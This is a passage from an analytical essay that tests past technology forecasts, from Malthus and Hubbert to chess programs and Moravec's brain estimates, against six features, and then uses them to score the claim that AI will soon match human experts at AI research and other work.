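Ramez Naam (2026) estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop in which AI speeds up AI research would need to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects AI to keep improving very fast, but thinks that ever better AI may be needed to keep up the present pace as ideas get harder to find. Naam published this in September, six weeks before METR's report. One of his points was that progress showed no sign of accelerating, but at Anthropic it apparently had. His estimate could still be right, because a doubling of the pace doesn't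 show that each improvement leads to a larger one.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about training language models, also accepts that AI is speeding up AI research, but in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) he expects a year or more of rapid progress without a takeoff. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) help explain how AI could speed up research without causing a takeoff. They compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that picks apples. A robot that reaches only the low branches saves a great deal of work at first, but people still have to pick the rest, and the savings continue only if the robot's reach keeps growing.

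The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that the limit is the work between tasks. People can hand a task to AI once they understand it well enough to specify it, he says, but they are left with choosing, connecting and judging the tasks, which is hard to formalise. He cites software as a precedent. Many teams now have AI write almost all of their code, but they deliver software only moderately faster, and it's unclear whether users are better off. He also suspects that researchers who all use similar models will have similar ideas, so each becomes more productive while the field gains less.

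Narayanan's argument shows how much of the work AI must take over for Cotra's estimate to hold. If people must still do 20% of the original work at their old speed, research labour can become at most five times as productive, even if AI does the other 80% instantly. A tenfold gain requires leaving people at most 10%. Anthropic's chart of automation, to which Narayanan was responding, showed 0% of research tasks at the highest level, which seems to mean full autonomy. METR reported that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

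Ege Erdil, who estimated the returns to work on Stockfish, gave a median of 2040 for full automation in a debate in November 2026. He has long argued that research labour can't make up for a lack of computing, so an explosion driven by software alone is unlikely. He thinks AI still has to acquire several abilities that each require much more computation, and that computation will grow more slowly after 2030. His date is thirteen years after the AI Futures Project's, but his is for automating all work and theirs is for automating AI research, so the difference between their views is somewhat smaller.

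Economists have found that a feedback loop only slightly stronger than the threshold for explosive growth may take many decades to produce it. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* notes that tasks only people can do would hold back an economy full of AI workers, though automating new tasks quickly enough could offset this.

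## Which features separated the crossings that came from those that did not?

Whether AI can keep speeding up its own development is still disputed, but the outcomes of most older forecasts are clear enough to compare. The table gives four verdicts for each of sixteen forecasts, on the crossing, date, mechanism and consequence. A dash means there was no crossing to explain.

| Forecast | Crossing | Date | Mechanism | Consequence |
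|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population growth cancels every gain in food (Malthus, 1798) | Not since about 1800 | None given | – | No |
| Wheat runs short after 1931 (Crookes, 1898) | No | Miss | – | No |
| Mass famine in the 1970s (the Paddocks, 1967; Ehrlich, 1968) | No | Miss | – | No |
| British coal output stops growing within a century (Jevons, 1865) | Yes, 1913 | Hit | Partly | Partly |
| US oil output peaks in 1965 or 1970 (Hubbert, 1956) | Yes, 1970, but output passed that peak in 2018 | Hit for 1970 only | Yes | Partly |
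| World oil output peaks in about 2000 (Hubbert, 1956) | No | Miss | – | No |
| Five metals become scarcer by 1990 (Ehrlich's group, 1980) | No | Miss | – | No |
| Women outrun men in the marathon in 1998 (Whipp and Ward, 1992) | No | Miss | – | None claimed |
| X-rays or electron beams replace light in chip-making before 1990 (experts, about 1980) | No | Miss | – | No |
| Flash becomes as cheap as disk in 2026 (Floyer, 2021) | No | Almost certainly a miss | – | No |
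| Solar power undercuts new fossil-fuel plants (various, from about 2010) | Yes, in most places | Sooner than most expected | Mostly; dearer gas helped | Partly |
| A computer beats the chess champion in 1998 (Kurzweil, 1989) | Yes, 1997 | Hit | Yes | Not the insight into thought that Newell and Simon expected |
| A program beats the Go champion in about 2024 (Bostrom and Coulom, 2014) | Yes, 2016 | Miss; eight years too late | No; a new method did it | None claimed |
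| A $1,000 computer matches the brain's speed in the 2020s (Moravec, 1998) | Yes, about 2025 | Hit | Yes | Not due until 2050 |
| Software makes radiologists unnecessary in five to ten years (Hinton, 2016) | For some kinds of scan | Miss | Yes, for those scans | No |
| Transformative AI arrives in about 2052 (Cotra, 2020) | Not yet | Not due | Too early to judge | Too early to judge |

Without radiology, where the answer is "partly", and Cotra's forecast, fourteen cases remain. The curves crossed in six of them.

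No entry in the last column is a plain "yes", because even when the crossing came on time, the predicted result came late, only in part, or not at all. *Futurism's Track Record* similarly suggests that futurists in general were fairly good at judging what would be feasible but showed little ability to predict its long-term social consequences.

### Can the slower curve respond in time?

Higher prices, a new rival or a public warning can lead people to improve the slower technology. A forecaster who extends its old trend will then predict a crossing that doesn't come. Optical lithography is the best example. Delays to newer machines led the industry to improve the older ones far beyond the limit planners had set.

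US oil fits worst. Shale carried output past its old record, but only 48 years after the peak. While Middle Eastern crude was cheap, American companies had little reason to work on difficult rock, and even the price shocks of the 1970s did not bring output back to its peak. So it matters whether the slower curve can respond before the crossing date, and Hubbert correctly judged that better recovery methods would come too late.

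This feature sorts twelve of the fourteen cases correctly if we add the words "in time". Farmers, miners or engineers raised the slower curve in six of the eight failures, and no one did so in time in the six successes. The two exceptions are flash, whose own price rose, and the marathon. Men's marathon records improved more slowly than Whipp and Ward had assumed, but women's progress slowed even more, so women didn't catch up.

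### Does growth pay for its own continuation?

Some trends sustain themselves, while others use up what drives them. Cheaper solar panels attract buyers, whose orders make later panels cheaper still. Women's marathon times fell quickly while the sport was opening to women, but they couldn't keep falling at that pace once it was open. Forecasters who recognized this difference would have extended the solar trend and distrusted the marathon one.

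Flash memory is a difficult case because it had the same feedback loop as solar, in which sales bring down costs, yet demand from AI companies raised its price. Sales lower costs only after manufacturers have built more factories, and until then extra demand raises the price. A trend financed by its own sales is therefore good evidence about the next few decades but weak evidence about any particular year.

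A finite pool doesn't fix the date either, as de Solla Price's argument about the number of scientists showed.

### Do both curves share a unit?

Chess players and chess programs can play each other, so one rating scale measures both. Moravec had no such scale for brains and computers, so we can infer little about what machines can do from the arrival of a graphics card as fast as his estimate of the brain.

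Most comparisons lie between these two. Farmer and Lafond say that finding constant units is a ubiquitous problem in technology forecasting. Electricity is one of their favourable examples, since every power plant's output can be priced per kilowatt-hour. But making coal and nuclear power cleaner and safer has added to their cost, and solar panels produce electricity only when the sun shines. Television sets are an unfavourable example, because today's sets are much better than those from decades ago. Farmer and Lafond think better units would have made forecasts more accurate.

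The marathon is the worst fit for this pattern too. Men and women run the same distance and are timed in the same units, but the predicted crossing did not happen. A shared unit makes it easy to tell whether two curves have crossed, but it does not make a crossing more likely.

### How far does the forecast reach beyond its record?

When a forecast reaches τ years ahead from a record of m yearly changes, the squared error in Farmer and Lafond's model is proportional to

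τ × (1 + τ/m)

The ratio τ/m, the distance forecast ahead divided by the length of the record, measures how much uncertainty about the trend adds to the error from ordinary yearly shocks. The line through the chess ratings of 1967 and 1983 reached ten years ahead from a sixteen-year record, a ratio of about 0.6, and came within four years of the right date. Tatem and colleagues extrapolated 152 years ahead from about a century of sprint times, a ratio of about 1.5. Adding results from three more Olympics moved their predicted crossing by more than eighty years.

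Flash is again the worst fit. Floyer forecast six years ahead from seven years of data, a ratio of 0.9, so the forecast should have been much safer than the sprint forecast. But a sudden change in demand that a longer record would not have revealed moved the crossing by about a decade.

Farmer and Lafond's data include several such breaks in trend. They concluded that breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless, but they had excluded technologies that failed to improve. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) also found technological progress forecastable, with an error that grew steadily, typically by 2.5% for each year ahead. Farmer and Lafond later objected that its method, which treats departures from the trend as temporary, made less accurate short-term forecasts.

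### Does the mark stay where it is?

A mark can move because people redefine it or revise their estimate of where it lies, even if nothing in the world has changed. Copper is an example, since miners have extracted about twice the reserves listed in *The Limits to Growth*. By contrast, the mark in chess was the world champion, and everyone could see whether a computer had beaten him.

The forecasts based on the brain's computing power fit worst. The brain did not change between 1974 and 1998, but Moravec's estimate of its speed rose a hundredfold. Cotra's anchors differ by a factor of ten trillion. A fixed mark can be useless to a forecaster who can't measure it. It also doesn't make the rising curve any steadier, as AI's earlier-than-expected win at Go showed.

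### Does the consequence need anything else?

A technology usually needs complements, meaning other products, skills or permissions that make it useful. One generation of lithography machines had to wait for a new light-sensitive coating, and radiologists kept their jobs partly because reading images is only part of their work. Customers also have to want the result. Automated grocery and department stores were technically feasible by the late 1990s, according to the essay *the future is not what it used to be* (1998), but people did not want them.

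Solar power fits this feature worst. It needs storage and stronger grids to replace other power plants, and it had little of either, but its output still grew rapidly for thirty years. Other plants could cover the evenings while solar supplied a tiny share of the electricity. The shortage of storage began to matter only when midday power became plentiful. So a missing complement may limit how far a technology spreads without slowing it much at the start.

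### What larger samples show

Fourteen cases are few, so it is worth checking them against studies that graded forecasts by the dozen or the hundred.

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, published a list of 100 innovations they called very likely by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight experts graded each forecast on a five-point scale, from a remarkable success to "What were they thinking?" The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and widespread use of computers in business. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

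The table sets Albright's result beside three others. The three writers in the last row are Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein.

| Study | Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 from one book | 33 | A good average grade, for an innovation that had arrived | 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts with a stated year | Up to 10 | The event came within 30% of the forecast's span | 38–39% |
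| Fye and colleagues | The same | 11 or more | The same | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military forecasts for 2020 | 20–30 | The technology was available by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
| *the track record of futurists seems fine* | 389 predictions by three writers | 30 or more | Paid scorers judged the prediction correct | 44% |

The 14% and 76% figures differ because the two studies measured different things. Kott and Perconti asked whether a technology existed anywhere in the world by 2020, as a tested prototype, a product on sale or a system in use, so one that arrived in 2003 counted fully. Fye and colleagues also required the event to happen close to the predicted year. In terms of the four verdicts, Kott and Perconti mostly graded the crossing, while Fye and colleagues graded the date as well. The cases above show the same pattern. Simon and Newell, for example, were right about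 chess but thirty years off on the date.

Kott and Perconti's figure is probably also a little generous, because they left out vague forecasts and ones that open sources couldn't settle. But they also dropped the forecasters' caveats, which could have made some forecasts look worse. One of their sources was a novel by an Army intelligence officer.

The forecast horizon also matters within a single forecaster's record. Kurzweil published predictions for 2009 and 2019 in the same 1999 book. According to Holden Karnofsky's *the track record of futurists seems fine*, about as many of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 were true as false. For 2019, the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one.

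Fye and colleagues compared nine attributes of a forecast and found that only its method and horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative forecasts did better than qualitative ones. Jing Meng and colleagues reached a similar result for six energy technologies, according to CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* They made forecasts from past dates, up to ten years ahead, and compared them with costs in 2019. Four statistical models captured the actual cost within their stated ranges much more often than surveys of experts did. But both approaches underestimated how far costs would fall, and in five of the six technologies costs were below the median forecasts.

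Some tests of extrapolation are easy to pass. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of such tests, describes a study that fitted Moore's law to processor transistor counts from 1970 to 2014 and then forecast the next four years. All the real counts fell inside the predicted range, but the forecast covered less than a tenth as many years as the data behind it.

Several methods can also be wrong together. Lafond and colleagues found that when forecasts based on time erred, forecasts based on total production usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. Agreement between two extrapolations is therefore weak confirmation if both depend on the same trend.

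Three of the studies found that forecasts about computing were the most accurate. In Albright's study, about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with less than 50% in all other fields. Kott and Perconti gave forecasts about sensing, computing and communication an average score of 0.87, compared with 0.65 for those about weapons, vehicles and armour. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why from their data. Albright suggested that computing was easier to predict because its falling costs and rising capabilities were already visible in 1967. This supports looking for growth that funds its own continuation.

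*The future is not what it used to be* shows how unusual computing was. Someone in 1966 who extrapolated past progress in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than happened. Electronics was the one large field in which they would have expected too little.

Forecasters have also been much too sure of themselves. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the forecasts on their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, considers whether they meant this as a probability. Kahn and Wiener also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would take even bets "give or take a factor of five". Odds of five to one imply a probability of at most 83% for these, so they must have thought the forecasts on the main list were more likely than that. Only 45% of the main list came true. Karnofsky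 agrees that such forecasters were overconfident but thinks that getting 40 to 50% of interesting long-range predictions right is useful. The three writers got 25 of their 62 difficult predictions right, though Heinlein got only one of 17.

### Selection, hindsight and small numbers

The fourteen cases are not a representative sample, since several are famous because they failed. They are not independent either. The failed forecasts about wheat, famine, oil and metals all underestimated how much producers could expand supply in the twentieth century, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

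Even the larger studies graded only the technologies that forecasters predicted and left out the important ones that nobody predicted, a gap Kott and Perconti point out in their own study. A forecaster who foresaw ten minor gadgets but missed the internet would therefore get a perfect score.

The verdicts also depend on when they are made. Hubbert's forecast of American oil production looked like a clear success in 2008 but only a partial one ten years later. Flash storage has not become cheaper than disk, but it still may.

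Hindsight is the greater danger for the six features because they were drawn from the same cases used to test them. The words "in time" were added to the first feature only because US oil did not fit without them. Without those words, the feature sorts eleven of fourteen cases correctly. A feature assigned by coin toss would do at least as well about 3% of the time, so someone who tried twenty such features would have a 44% chance of finding at least one that did.

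In a later review of long-range forecasting, Muehlhauser complains more broadly that very few studies let us say with confidence why some forecasts were more accurate than others. Most also lack a baseline, such as what a simple extrapolation or a poll of educated people would have predicted at the time. Without one, a high score may mean only that the forecasts were easy. The six features are therefore better used as a list of questions than as a formula for calculating a probability.

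### Scoring the AI argument

The AI argument is that AI is improving so fast that it will soon match human experts, first at AI research and then at most other work. The table gives the strongest reading on each side.

| Feature | For an early crossing | Against | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower curve responds | Human skill improves very slowly | Alarm may slow AI instead | Favourable |
| Growth pays for itself | Revenue buys more chips, and AI does more of the research | Money, chips and power can't multiply at this pace for long, and ideas may get harder to find | Open |
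| Shared unit | People and AI attempt the same tasks | Scores on tests overstate performance on real work | Mixed |
| Record against distance | Seven years of data for marks a year or two away | The fastest trend rests on less than three years | Favourable for near marks only |
| Fixed mark | A named test can't move | Definitions of human-level AI differ by decades | Unfavourable |
| Complements | AI may supply some of them itself | Jobs need judgement, permission and physical work | Unfavourable for jobs, open for AI research |

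The argument that AI will overtake people is strongest on the slower curve, human ability. People can't learn much faster just because a machine is catching up with them, although they can use AI to raise their own output. The rising curve is less certain, since governments or companies could deliberately hold AI back. The closest precedent among the cases is population, which India and other countries tried to hold down by policy, but births also fell in countries that made no such attempt.

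The second feature depends on the research-feedback condition, which is that AI improves research faster than ideas get harder to find. Published estimates disagree on whether it holds. If it does, AI progress will look like solar power's, only faster. If not, progress will depend on budgets that can't keep multiplying. Flash also suggests a more immediate problem, which is that a sudden rise in demand can raise the price of an input for years before lowering it. AI companies are bidding for the same chips.

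The quality of the shared unit varies by field. In mathematics it is excellent, because a proof that passes a computer check is equally valid whoever wrote it. In software, METR's hours of human work are a much better unit than Moravec's operations per second, but the time horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their employees' work were far shorter than those on METR's scale. Work that no program can grade has almost no shared unit.

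A forecast that AI will soon complete tasks that take a working month extrapolates about seven years of data by between six months and a little over two years. The ratio of the forecast's reach to the length of the record is at most about 0.3, half that of the chess forecast. For a milestone twenty years away, the ratio would be nearly three, twice that of the sprint forecast. The record therefore supports statements about task lengths in 2027 much better than statements about the whole economy in the 2040s.

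The mark is the weakest point for anyone who wants to score the argument, because an unclear or shifting mark lets both sides claim to have been right. Sarma and colleagues define human-level AI as able to do most economically valuable work, while the surveys they cite ask about outperforming people at every task. Even under one definition, they report, the wording of a question can shift the median date by ten to fifteen years. People in the same organisation looking at the same data also reach very different conclusions. Tests with fixed marks avoid the problem, but the best models often score near the maximum on the leading tests within two years of release, and forecasters then need a new mark.

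Complements matter more for jobs than for AI research. An AI company needs few permissions to let AI write its code and run its experiments, whereas a hospital needs regulators, insurers and patients to accept a program's diagnosis. The strongest reply from people who expect rapid change is that AI differs from a lithography machine, which could not invent the coating it lacked. A sufficiently general AI could do part of the missing work, such as redesigning an office's procedures, but it could not sign a medical report that the law reserves for a doctor.

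Solar power suggests how both sides could be right for a while. AI can spread quickly as long as people fill the gaps around it, just as other power plants supplied electricity in the evenings, when solar could not. The missing complements would start to limit AI only once it did a large share of the work, so fast early growth would be weak evidence of how far it could go.
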